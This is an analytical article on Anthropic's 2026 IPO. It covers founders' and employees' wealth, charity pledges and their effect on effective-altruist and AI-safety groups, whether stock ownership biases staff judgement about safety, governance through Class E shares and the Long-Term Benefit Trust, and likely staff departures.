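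Amodei has benefited from the concentration of wealth he warned about, as his own fortune rose more than fivefold between the essay and the IPO. The pledge would only partly reduce that concentration. At the offer price, each founder would keep about $4 billion after giving away 80%, slightly more than Forbes estimated each of them had in January.

### Richer than 45 million families

After the first day of trading, Steven Rattner calculated that Anthropic's founders and employees had more wealth than the bottom third of Americans combined. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households* (2026) compared them with households instead. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, used 45 million families, and others have used the poorest 100 million Americans. These are versions of the same claim, because the United States has roughly 135 million households,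 and a third of them, about 45 million, contain somewhat more than 100 million people.

Rattner's total was $433 billion at the first close of $97.17, or about $9,600 for each of 45 million families. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, the 25th percentile of net worth was roughly $27,000, so most of the bottom third had less than that, and many owed more than they owned. An average near $9,600 is therefore plausible.

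The debts also make the comparison less striking than it sounds. Cooke (2026), in *Why Anthropic’s ‘45 Million Families’ Wealth Stat Misleads*, calls it "completely meaningless" because a similar comparison can be made for almost anyone with a positive net worth. He notes that Senator Bernie Sanders, with an estimated $1 million to $3 million, has more wealth than 38 million families combined.

If 38 million families together have about nothing, as Cooke's figure implies, then the next seven million in Rattner's comparison have nearly all of the $433 billion, or around $62,000 each. Sanders's wealth alone matches that of the first 38 million families, and the wealth of the founders and staff of a company worth more than a trillion dollars matches that of only seven million more.

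For the same reason, the claim hardly depends on the share price. At the November low of $73.85, the group's holdings were worth about $329 billion, more than the wealth of about 43 million families. At the early December price, the number was about 47 million families. If tax took half of the $433 billion, the remainder would still exceed the wealth of more than 41 million families.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result mostly reflects how little the poorest third of American families own. That is worth knowing, so Cooke goes too far in calling it meaningless. But it is a poor measure of Anthropic's wealth, because any one of the company's thousands of new millionaires could make nearly the same boast as Sanders.

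Amodei's Rockefeller comparison is a better test. If $600 billion is 2% of American output, then Rattner's $433 billion is about 1.4%, shared among some 5,300 people. One founder's $19.9 billion is less than 0.1%. Anthropic has made an unusually large number of people rich, but none of them is nearly as rich, relative to the economy, as Rockefeller was. Smith raises a more serious worry about the whole industry, which is what happens to American society if only the people who work in AI get rich.

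### Will the founders keep their promise?

The record of similar promises is poor. The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, asks billionaires to give away at least half of their wealth. Only 36% of the original signers who have died had met that target. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, said that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, have suggested pressing Anthropic's founders to make their pledges legally binding.

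The founders could also find it hard to give away so much. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that connects donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that putting large sums to use is difficult and "not an automatic step". Coefficient Giving, the funder that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up, has directed just over $8 billion since 2014. The founders' pledge was worth $111 billion at the offer price, almost 14 times as much. To give that away over 20 years, they would have to donate about $5.5 billion a year, even if the stock never rose again.

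Soskis nevertheless sees some reason to expect faster giving this time, because people in AI feel both "extreme peril" and great promise. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, also expects AI workers to give sooner than earlier generations did, though his company benefits if they do. Daniela Amodei has said that the founders see philanthropy as part of how Anthropic should operate, according to Fortune (2026).

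A gift to a donor-advised fund would be irrevocable, but American law does not require these funds to pay out a minimum amount each year. Private foundations, by contrast, generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets annually. A founder could therefore formally fulfil the whole pledge while working charities waited decades for the money.

Moskovitz and Tuna have already moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit. The founders could also transfer shares in stages as the lock-up ends. A large first transfer in 2027 would be much better evidence of their intentions than another statement.

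### Who chooses the causes

Even if the seven founders give everything they promised, they will decide where it goes, whereas elected governments would decide how to spend money raised by a tax. Emanuel wants to change the tax code so that less wealth stays with a few people. Hana Ivanhoe of the anti-poverty group Oxfam America told Fore that the IPO was making a rich few richer "at the expense of everyone else".

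Defenders of private giving point to its results. The moral philosopher Peter Singer, whose work has influenced many technology donors, called the new wealth "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" for fighting extreme poverty. Voters in rich countries tend to spend little on people abroad and less on animals, so private donors often pay for work that governments neglect. Amodei also called for progressive taxation in the January essay, and does not treat giving as a replacement for taxes.

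Anthropic's employees may spread their donations more widely than the founders do, since half of 5,300 people is 2,650 donors, each with their own interests. But many AI workers have similar ideas about which problems matter, and charities linked to effective altruism expect to gain the most. These charities work mainly on global health, animal welfare and preventing serious harm from advanced AI (AI safety).

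### AI safety groups and Anthropic's share price

The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* describes effective altruism as still recovering from the collapse of FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest backers. Many groups, including some that worked on AI safety, lost grants they had been counting on.

A fall in Anthropic's share price would be enough to cause trouble. It is a bigger danger than a repeat of the FTX fraud, because Anthropic is a real business with large revenues. Each $1 change in the share price moves the combined value of the staff pledges and their match by about $0.8 billion. Between the first close and the November low, they lost roughly $19 billion in value, more than twice what Coefficient Giving has directed in its whole history.

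Some charities are planning for the expected money. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health programmes, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding from others. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of the mobile phones that recipients need. Both plans make sense if the donations arrive, but GiveDirectly's chief executive, Nick Allardice, called his optimism "cautious".

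Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder. He expects midsize donors to play a disproportionately large role. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, also sees plenty of room for other organisations and does not expect his own to dominate.

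Having more donors would protect a charity if one of them lost interest, but much less if Anthropic's stock crashed, because employees whose wealth is in the company would all become poorer at once. A charity can limit the damage by keeping a reserve and selling donated shares as soon as it is allowed to, but it can't protect the value of shares that donors have promised and not yet given.

AI safety groups also have a conflict of interest that malaria charities do not. Some of them test Anthropic's models, criticise its decisions or campaign for laws that could reduce its profits. If they succeed in slowing the company down, their funding could shrink. Wei Dai's fear that owning the stock would bias him also applies to safety groups that hold donated shares or whose main donors hold shares.

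A safety group that sold its shares promptly would no longer have a direct stake in Anthropic, and a donor-advised fund that had already sold its stock could keep making grants after a crash. But safety groups would still be under pressure to stay on good terms with donors who work at Anthropic. Groups that want to judge the company freely will need substantial funding from people who have no stake in it.

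## Money and mission inside the company

The people who build Anthropic's models have the same conflict of interest as the safety groups that rely on its stock, and they own far more of it. Dario Amodei worried about this before the listing. *Scoop* (Axios, 24 August 2026) cites a person familiar with the company who said Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Fore, in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, adds that he was concerned about keeping employees who cared about the mission once so much money was at stake.

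### The stock-to-zero question

Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might cost revenue. A former employee said Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script the interviews.

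One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, about answering the interview question honestly, "no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0". The candidate wanted to do good "while building a sustaining business", and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Hardly anyone would be happy to lose most of their savings. Anthropic needs to know whether an employee would support the decision anyway, and a question about feelings tests that only indirectly.

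Two former employees said the question was not previously part of the hiring process, but posts on Blind show that candidates were asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held culture interviews "since day one". The question was probably added to an existing interview around 2025. More than half of the staff joined in 2026, so most current employees have probably answered some version of it.

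The interview question is a weak filter because candidates can rehearse their answers, and those who care only about money have the most reason to do so. Some candidates pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, and the question has been available in the press since August.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking him in 2022 whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and adding that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov took few notes and gives only the gist of conversations, so the fraction may be wrong (the founders' public pledge is 80%). Agreeing to such a pledge means giving up money, so it is stronger evidence of a candidate's motives than the answer to a hypothetical question. Newer employees have less reason to agree, because Anthropic matches their gifts less generously.

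### Pay offers

Candidates cannot negotiate their pay, according to Axios's source. Those who care more about money therefore cannot bargain for more, but the offers are already high. On 1 November, Fore found Anthropic advertising base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. The top of that range is well above Dario Amodei's 2025 salary. Anthropic said in its October filing that competition for qualified employees was "exceptionally intense".

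The stock matters more than the salary. The median employee holds close to $10 million in stock at the offer price, which equals about 12 years of pay at the top of that range and 29 years at the bottom. No interview question can make candidates ignore that much money, and a person can care about both the money and the mission. At best, the interview can screen out people who openly say they came for the money.

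### Growth and the break with the safety movement

When Anthropic listed, at least four in five of its employees had been there for less than two years. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan, for a Fortune article on 28 November, that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of the early employees had come from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Several former employees said that the founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders neglected safety and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology.

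Five people are a small sample, and former employees often have grievances, but Anthropic's job advertisements support their account. Of the more than 600 vacancies that Fore counted, about 120 were in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Hiring in that ratio will change the company, whatever its interviewers ask candidates.

Amodei spends up to 40% of his time on company culture, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. He gives regular talks to the staff, answers employees' questions in a Slack channel, and tries to avoid what he calls "corpo speak", Fortune reported. This probably helps thousands of new employees understand the mission. But because they learn it largely from him, they could be slower to notice if he departs from it.

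Some former allies think he already has. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows see Anthropic as "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler cited no survey. People can also hold this view without having a low opinion of Anthropic's culture, because anyone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone will worry most about whichever company is furthest ahead.

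On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic told investors that recursive self-improvement was the core of its business plan and warned that it would lose to its rivals without it.

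An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company "has sought to create a race to the top on safety" and remains true to its vision. The idea is to succeed commercially while building AI carefully, so that rivals have to compete on safety too. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) describes an example from Amodei's 30 November essay. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says this has led rivals to look more closely at Anthropic's policies.

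The method depends on recruits giving their real reasons. Someone who chose Anthropic for its stock can still write to a rival that the reason was safety, because that sounds better. As the stock becomes more valuable, a rival has more reason to doubt such letters and raise its pay instead.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. It lost government contracts after refusing to let the US military use its technology without restrictions, and it limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. Axios doubts that these decisions cost money overall, since the Claude app topped the US app charts after the dispute with the military.

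In the same essay, he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But Fortune reported that earlier in 2026 the company had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, to remove a pledge to stop training. By refusing one customer, its leaders showed that they will give up some revenue, but the pledge could have obliged them to give up much more. What they would do in the scenario from the interview question now depends on their own judgement, and Mowshowitz expects them to slow down only if the whole industry does.

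### Houses, relatives and charity

Employees have mostly described modest plans for their money. Kanchwala's *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* summarises a New York Times report from the week of the listing, in which wealth managers said clients were asking about houses, furniture and helping relatives. By contrast, when Facebook listed in 2012, newly rich engineers turned up in expensive sports cars.

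Some employees had begun buying homes months earlier, using stock they expected to own as financial backing. Estate agents expect many of them to move to family neighbourhoods such as Noe Valley and Potrero Hill. The agents describe the buyers as young, often with children, and looking for large modern homes with strong security. Some buy through companies to hide their names.

At Terzo, a Mediterranean restaurant in San Francisco, groups of employees of AI companies regularly book a private wine room with a $2,000 minimum, then drink water and spend less than that. This anecdote is a poor guide to what several thousand people will do once they can sell more stock. The New York Times cautioned that luxury spending could still come.

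Most employees could not have spent lavishly in November anyway. The median San Francisco house cost $2.39 million in October, according to the brokerage Compass, so a 20% deposit was $478,000. The hypothetical engineer with 100,000 options had about $434,000 after tax if she sold everything she could on the first day. To buy the house outright, she would have had to sell about 55,000 options at that day's closing price, more than the lock-up lets her sell before the spring.

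House prices had risen 29% in the year to October, before the listing, and nine San Francisco homes sold for more than $10 million that month. People outside Anthropic were also buying homes with AI money. The property company Redfin estimated that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI could together afford nearly a third of homes in the San Francisco market.

Charities also expect some of the money. The Wild Animal Initiative has received donations of about $100,000 and $50,000 from Anthropic employees and is now discussing gifts worth millions with some of them.

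### Does owning the stock bias judgement about safety?

A common worry about AI companies is that people who own a lot of their stock cannot judge safety fairly. Applied to Anthropic, the argument has four premises:

1. Employees hold most of their wealth in Anthropic stock.
2. Slowing down for safety would lower the share price.
3. People tend to believe what it pays them to believe.
4. Employees' beliefs affect how carefully the company acts.

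If all four are true, Anthropic will tend to be less careful than it would be with the same staff and no stock.

Most employees' wealth is in Anthropic stock, and the lock-up will keep much of it there for months. Even if the engineer sells all she can by spring 2027, she will still have 55,000 of her 100,000 options. At a steady share price, more than half of her wealth would depend on Anthropic, as would her salary. Colleagues who borrowed against their stock to buy a house are more exposed than she is. Diversification is a good answer to the argument, but most employees will have to wait until well into 2027 to diversify.

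Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's interest in the share price less than it seems to. An employee who joined in 2022, owned 100,000 shares and pledged half of them would lose $50,000 of her own money for each $1 fall in the price, instead of $100,000. But with Anthropic's three-for-one match, her charities would lose $200,000. If she believes that her donations save lives, she may care more about the share price than she did before the pledge, and feel better about caring.

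The premise that a slowdown would lower Anthropic's share price is strongest for a halt by Anthropic alone and much weaker for everyday safety work. If Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would overtake it, and it would still have computing commitments that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. A 20% fall from the first close would cost the engineer $1.9 million before tax, more than five years of pay at the bottom of the advertised salary range. If all the leading companies slowed down together, Anthropic could keep its position, though investors would wait longer for the growth they had paid for. Smaller precautions, such as more testing before a release, might cost very little or even attract customers.

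There is good evidence that money affects judgement even when people try to be fair. In experiments in the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave volunteers the file of a real lawsuit and asked them to predict the judge's award. Those who played the plaintiff predicted higher awards than those who played the defendant, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus. Anthropic seems to accept that money can have this effect, since it describes the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as "financially disinterested". A financial stake could distort an engineer's judgement as well as a trustee's.

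A financial stake can bias employees' judgment of risk even though they would also suffer in a catastrophe. Nobody would knowingly risk their life for a higher share price, but bias seldom involves a knowing choice. It makes the danger look smaller, so people don't see that they are trading safety for money.

Wealth can also make it easier for employees to speak up, and those with the largest stakes are the freest to object once they have sold some shares. An early employee with $150 million in options who sold a tenth on the first day would have about $7 million after tax and never need to work again. She could oppose a release without fearing for her job. A colleague hired in 2026 whose RSUs have not vested could lose nearly everything if dismissed.

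Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September before any of his stock had vested, treated his lack of a stake as a reason to trust his warnings. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September.

Ordinary staff make many of the company's decisions, so their beliefs matter. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the LTBT has no authority over daily management, and executives and staff decide how to build and release Claude. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar he interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that the board make that decision. Long before any release,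 researchers also have to judge whether a worrying test result is serious enough to report.

On this argument, Anthropic's staff are probably somewhat too ready to believe that its models are safe enough, especially while they cannot sell most of their stock. The argument cannot show how large the bias is or that any particular decision was wrong. Anthropic could look for the bias by surveying employees anonymously about safety before and after they sell. Outside evaluators who own no Anthropic stock would address the problem more directly, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to let some of them work inside the company.

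### Class E shares and the trust

The bias would matter most if employees could vote on who controls the company, which their Class E shares may let them do. Anthropic's October filing summarises these votes as covering "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". That wording suggests that employees could approve or block changes to particular rules, but not vote on ordinary business.

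Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the LTBT. If so, they could presumably take away its power over the board or replace the trustees. The trust does not make individual decisions about models, so they would have none to reverse.

In the company's charter before the listing, loops found nothing that let shareholders override the LTBT. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But loops assumed that the unpublished trust agreement contained some way to dissolve the trust, and a law paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June concluded that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end it. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to end the trust has moved from outside investors towards the founders and staff.

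His reading is plausible and fits Stokel-Walker's finding that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. The founders and employees probably vote separately, so that neither group can act without the other. If so, Class E protects the LTBT from the founders acting alone, but also lets the two groups remove it when they agree.

Suppose the directors the trustees chose halted a new model and the share price fell by half. The median employee would lose around $5 million on paper. If the founders opposed the halt, they could ask employees to help end the trust's control of the board. Each employee's vote would then affect both safety and most of her own savings.

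OpenAI's staff had no such vote in November 2023, when its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. They revolted anyway and, together with investors, forced his return within four days. They had a financial reason, because a planned sale of employee shares was at risk, but many were also loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little. An independent review later found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence that employees put money before safety, but it shows how quickly they can overturn a board's decision.

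Employees could also use their votes to defend caution. If the founders wanted to remove the LTBT to move faster, staff who joined for the mission could vote against it. They might judge the danger better than the trustees, who include, according to Lichtenberg, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Frazier called the reliance on a few trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped choose the first ones.

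The outcome might depend on the newest staff. If each employee has one vote, the roughly 3,000 people hired in 2026 have 57% of the votes, enough for a simple majority. If a change needs 60% or more, the 2,300 who joined earlier could block it. Amodei's doubts about why newer employees joined would then matter for control of the company as well as its culture.

Employees can sell their other stock and keep these votes. Those who have sold most of it will have much less money at stake when they vote, but few can sell that much before the lock-up eases in 2027.

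## Departures and retention

Employees' stock may bias their judgement, and it also affects how long they stay. Someone hired in 2026 loses most of their stock by leaving, while someone hired in 2022 has earned most or all of their first grant and may never need another salary. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the prospect of a wave of departures in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* It is too early to tell whether the listing will cause one, because most staff can sell little before spring 2027 and the best-known exits of 2026 came before the listing.

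### What a leaver keeps and loses

An employee who resigns normally keeps her shares, forfeits her unvested awards and has about three months to exercise her vested options.

The table shows three hypothetical employees on listing day. Each has one grant that vests evenly over four years. The values are the low ends of Benson's estimates, scaled to the offer price of $83.

| Hired | Vested | Value of the grant | Kept on leaving | Lost on leaving |
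| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | 60% | $140 million | $84 million | $56 million |
| July 2025 | 35% | $49 million | $17 million | $32 million |
| February 2026 | 20% | $7 million | $1.4 million | $5.6 million |

The 2026 hire would leave with about $650,000 after tax, too little to buy a typical San Francisco house. If she stayed, she would earn another $1.75 million of stock a year, two to five times the salary that Anthropic advertises for senior engineers. The 2024 hire would lose ten times as much by leaving, but she would need it far less because she would still have around $39 million after tax.

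Her stock also has less room to grow than it did. Between early 2024 and the IPO, the share price rose nearly 28-fold, from about $3 to $83. Another rise of that size would make Anthropic worth about $42 trillion, more than the yearly output of the United States. An employee who wants stock that could grow that much has to look for a younger company.

The lock-up gives employees who own their shares outright little reason to stay, because it also covers former employees, who can sell on the same dates as current ones. But it can make leaving hard for employees with options. The hypothetical engineer with 100,000 options still had 90,000 after selling all she could on the first day. If she had resigned that evening, she would have had until about 19 February to exercise them. At the first day's closing price, exercising them would have cost her $262,000 plus about $4.6 million in tax, most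 of it due at once. She had kept only $434,000 from her first-day sale, and the lock-up would have stopped her from selling any of the new shares to cover the rest.

She would therefore have had to borrow several million dollars or give up most of an $8.5 million gain. Some companies let employees who leave keep their vested options for years. If Anthropic does, she could have resigned without having to do either.

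A rising share price also makes it more expensive for employees to leave. An RSU award worth $1 million in June, at $59 a share, was worth about $2 million at the early December price. A rival that matched the original $1 million would be offering about half the award's December value. If the price fell below $59, a new award elsewhere could easily be worth more than the old one.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

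Jacob Coxon's resignation, the most widely noticed departure of 2026, had little to do with wealth. He announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as writing that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The headline gives his time at "the lab" as three years, but that figure includes his time at both companies.

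Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Axios that stock starts to vest after six. The size of his award is not public. Benson estimates that the average person hired in 2026 had $7 million to $14 million in stock at the offer price. On a four-year schedule, an eighth of that would vest at six months, so an average hire with four months at the company would have vested between $0.9 million and $1.75 million by staying two more.

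That sacrifice makes a financial motive for his warning seem unlikely. Coxon still owned stock in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his posts criticised OpenAI too, so the stock gave him a reason to keep quiet. Axios contrasts him with researchers who resigned from Google over safety after years there, when their stock had presumably vested.

Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He resigned because he feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead the company to skip steps in overseeing its models, so his departure is weak evidence about how Anthropic behaved while he was there.

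Some colleagues shared Coxon's view and stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A researcher who believes the danger is real may stay because he expects to reduce it from the inside, and a large unvested award gives him a financial incentive to believe he can. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason matters.

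Coxon continued his campaign after leaving. Nolan reports that he spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing.

### The Claude Code departures

Three well-known members of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, left between 23 and 30 October. The fullest account is *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost that draws on their public statements. Claude Code is one of Anthropic's most successful products. In February, Anthropic said Claude Code's annualised revenue was above $2.5 billion.

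Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version, left on 23 October and called it the hardest decision of his career. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer well known among the tool's users, announced his departure the next day and planned to rest before starting anything new. Cat Wu, the head of product, left on 30 October.

On 5 November, Wu announced that she was joining OpenAI to lead product management for its core products. She said she admired how OpenAI had brought AI to more than a billion people. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, stayed at Anthropic. He and Wu had both left in July 2025 for Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, and returned within two weeks.

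All three spoke well of Anthropic, and none gave a specific reason for leaving. Leaving before the IPO probably cost them very little, although TMTPost wondered why anyone would go just before such a valuable listing. Wu joined in August 2024, so on the usual schedule she had vested slightly more than half of her first grant. By leaving 20 days before the listing instead of on the day, she gave up less than 2% of that grant. Private companies also commonly let departing employees keep RSUs once they have met the service requirement, even if the IPO comes later.

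None of the three had cash from selling shares on the public market when they left, so their departures cannot show how employees behave once they have it. They may have sold shares in the February tender offer, but the sellers' names are not public. Even without cash, the prospect of a listing within weeks could have made it easier to quit.

Most of the news since the listing concerns people who had already left. Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026), published on 25 November, repeated a claim by an anonymous X account that Shihipar had joined OpenAI too, which neither he nor OpenAI had confirmed. The article also reported that another Anthropic employee, Austin Lau, had announced a move to OpenAI in early November.

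### How many people normally leave

The choices of a few well-known employees reveal little about turnover at a company of 5,300 people. The best-known outside estimate comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment histories. Its 2025 *State of Talent* report estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

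An 80% chance of staying two years means roughly 11% of staff leave each year. At Anthropic's present size, that would be about 560 people a year, or 47 a month, even without the IPO. The press named four people who left in October or early November, but ten times as many departures in a month would still be normal turnover.

The estimate is old and describes a much smaller company, so the rate in 2026 may be quite different. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Wu and Lau moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, but two moves are too few to show that the trend has reversed.

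EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months. Growth alone is enough to explain that figure, so it doesn't show that people are leaving. If Anthropic hired 3,000 of its 5,300 employees at an even pace between January and September 2026, the median employee joined around the start of February, even if nobody ever left.

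Kedrosky's figure is more useful for judging how many people have a strong reason to stay. An employee who has worked nine months has vested less than a fifth of a four-year grant, so at least half the staff would forfeit more than 80% of their first grant if they resigned now.

In its October filing, Anthropic lists retention as a risk and calls itself "highly dependent on the continued service" of its co-founders, senior managers and key technical employees, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). The company also warns that losing its culture as it grows could harm the business. Nearly every technology company includes similar warnings in its prospectus, so they are little evidence that Anthropic expects many departures.

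Two other figures from Anthropic help show how much a departure might affect the company. Revenue per employee was above $6.6 million in the year to September, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. The share of junior staff in technical departments has fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025, as AI agents have taken on more of the work. Anthropic may therefore have fewer people in training to replace an experienced engineer, though the agents could do part of the work of someone who leaves.

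### What happened after earlier IPOs

Comparing companies before and after they list is misleading, because companies tend to list when things are going unusually well. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) addresses this problem by comparing about 1,500 American firms that listed between 1985 and 2003 with just over 300 that filed for an IPO and then withdrew.

The two groups could still differ, since weaker firms may be more likely to withdraw. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each firm filed, because more firms cancelled their IPOs when the index fell. A two-month fall in the market has little to do with how inventive a particular firm will be over the next five years, so it works somewhat like a coin toss for whether a firm lists.

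After firms went public, the quality of their patents, measured by citations from later patents, fell by about 40% relative to firms that stayed private. Inventors at the listed firms were about 18% more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less valuable work. The listed firms made up for part of the loss by hiring new inventors and buying more patents from outside.

Bernstein's results do not show that inventors left because they were rich. An IPO also exposes managers to pressure from shareholders, which may make them choose safer projects that good researchers find boring. Bernstein found a smaller decline at firms whose managers were better protected from shareholders, which supports this explanation. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, so shareholder pressure should have less effect there.

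*Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), by Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie, linked American census records of workers and employers and used market movements to compare completed and withdrawn IPOs. Going public made employees more likely to leave for start-ups, but no more likely to leave for established firms. If employees had mainly left because they disliked working for a public company, departures to established private firms should have risen too. The paper also found evidence that stock wealth helped employees bear the risk of joining or founding a young company.

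*The Option to Quit* (2018), a later study by Serdar Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep, fits the view that unvested stock delays departures without preventing them. It examined firms that granted options to a large part of their staff. Turnover fell in the years after a large grant, then rose in the third year by about as much as it had fallen in total.

Wealth by itself makes most people work only a little less. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish lottery winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize, or roughly $11,000 a year for someone who won $1 million. But few of those prizes came close to what an early Anthropic employee has, and a person with $39 million may behave quite differently from one with $1 million.

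Nvidia is an encouraging precedent for Anthropic. The chip maker's share price more than tripled in 2023, making many of its employees rich, and they could sell vested stock without waiting for an IPO lock-up to end. Yet its reported staff turnover fell from 5.3% to 2.7% over the following year, probably because unvested RSUs had also risen in value, so an employee with two years left to vest had much more to gain by staying.

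### How far this applies to Anthropic

The studies are a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect at Anthropic but a poor guide to its size. Most of the firms in Bernstein's sample were much smaller than Anthropic. His method also measures the effect at firms that might withdraw their IPOs if the market fell. Anthropic had orders for about six times the shares on offer, so it was never close to withdrawing. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, because companies publish much of it or keep it secret.

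The timing will probably differ too, because Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages until late 2027. Any departures should therefore be more spread out, which would make them easier for the company to manage and harder for outsiders to notice.

Rivals make the largest difference. Babina and her colleagues found no rise in moves to established firms, but Wu and Lau both went to OpenAI, which has not yet listed and can still offer pre-IPO stock. A rival would have to offer $32 million to replace the unvested stock of the hypothetical employee hired in July 2025. It may be able to afford that for one outstanding researcher, but doing the same for a hundred people would cost $3.2 billion. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that companies will pay such sums for a few people.

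Leaving to found a company is also easier in AI than in most industries, despite the cost of computing. In 2025, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, before it had released a product. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

A general exodus in 2027 is unlikely, because more than half the staff would lose most of their stock by leaving. Departures are more likely among the roughly 940 people hired by the end of 2024, who can best afford to go. They also know the most about how Anthropic builds its models, and many joined when it was a small group worried about safety. If a quarter of them left in a year, that would be about 235 people, or only 4% of the staff, so overall turnover could look healthy while the company lost much of its early team.

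### When the lock-up will test retention

Most of the stock in the four releases between 15 December and 2 February likely belongs to outside investors, so the releases will probably reveal little about staff. If heavy selling lowered the share price, however, employees' unvested awards would be worth less, which could affect retention.

The first serious test of retention should come by early April 2027, when staff can sell another 35% of their stock after the 2026 results. By then, someone with ten times the options of the hypothetical engineer could have more than $16 million in cash after tax. Resignations may also cluster a little later, since people often wait for a bonus or a vesting date before giving notice.

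The co-founders' lock-up starts to ease in mid-May, and the last locked shares should be free to sell by about November 2027. For most people hired recently, vesting will matter more than these dates. Someone who joined in February 2026 will finish vesting their first grant in February 2030. If the pattern in *The Option to Quit* holds, many who stay through 2027 will leave when their largest grants finish vesting, unless Anthropic gives them new ones.

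Departures broken down by hiring year would be the most useful evidence of why employees leave. If they leave because they have cash, resignations should rise after April among those hired before 2025, but hardly at all among those hired in 2026, who will have vested little. If rivals' offers matter more, recent hires should leave too, and more of them should go to OpenAI, Google or Meta than to start-ups.
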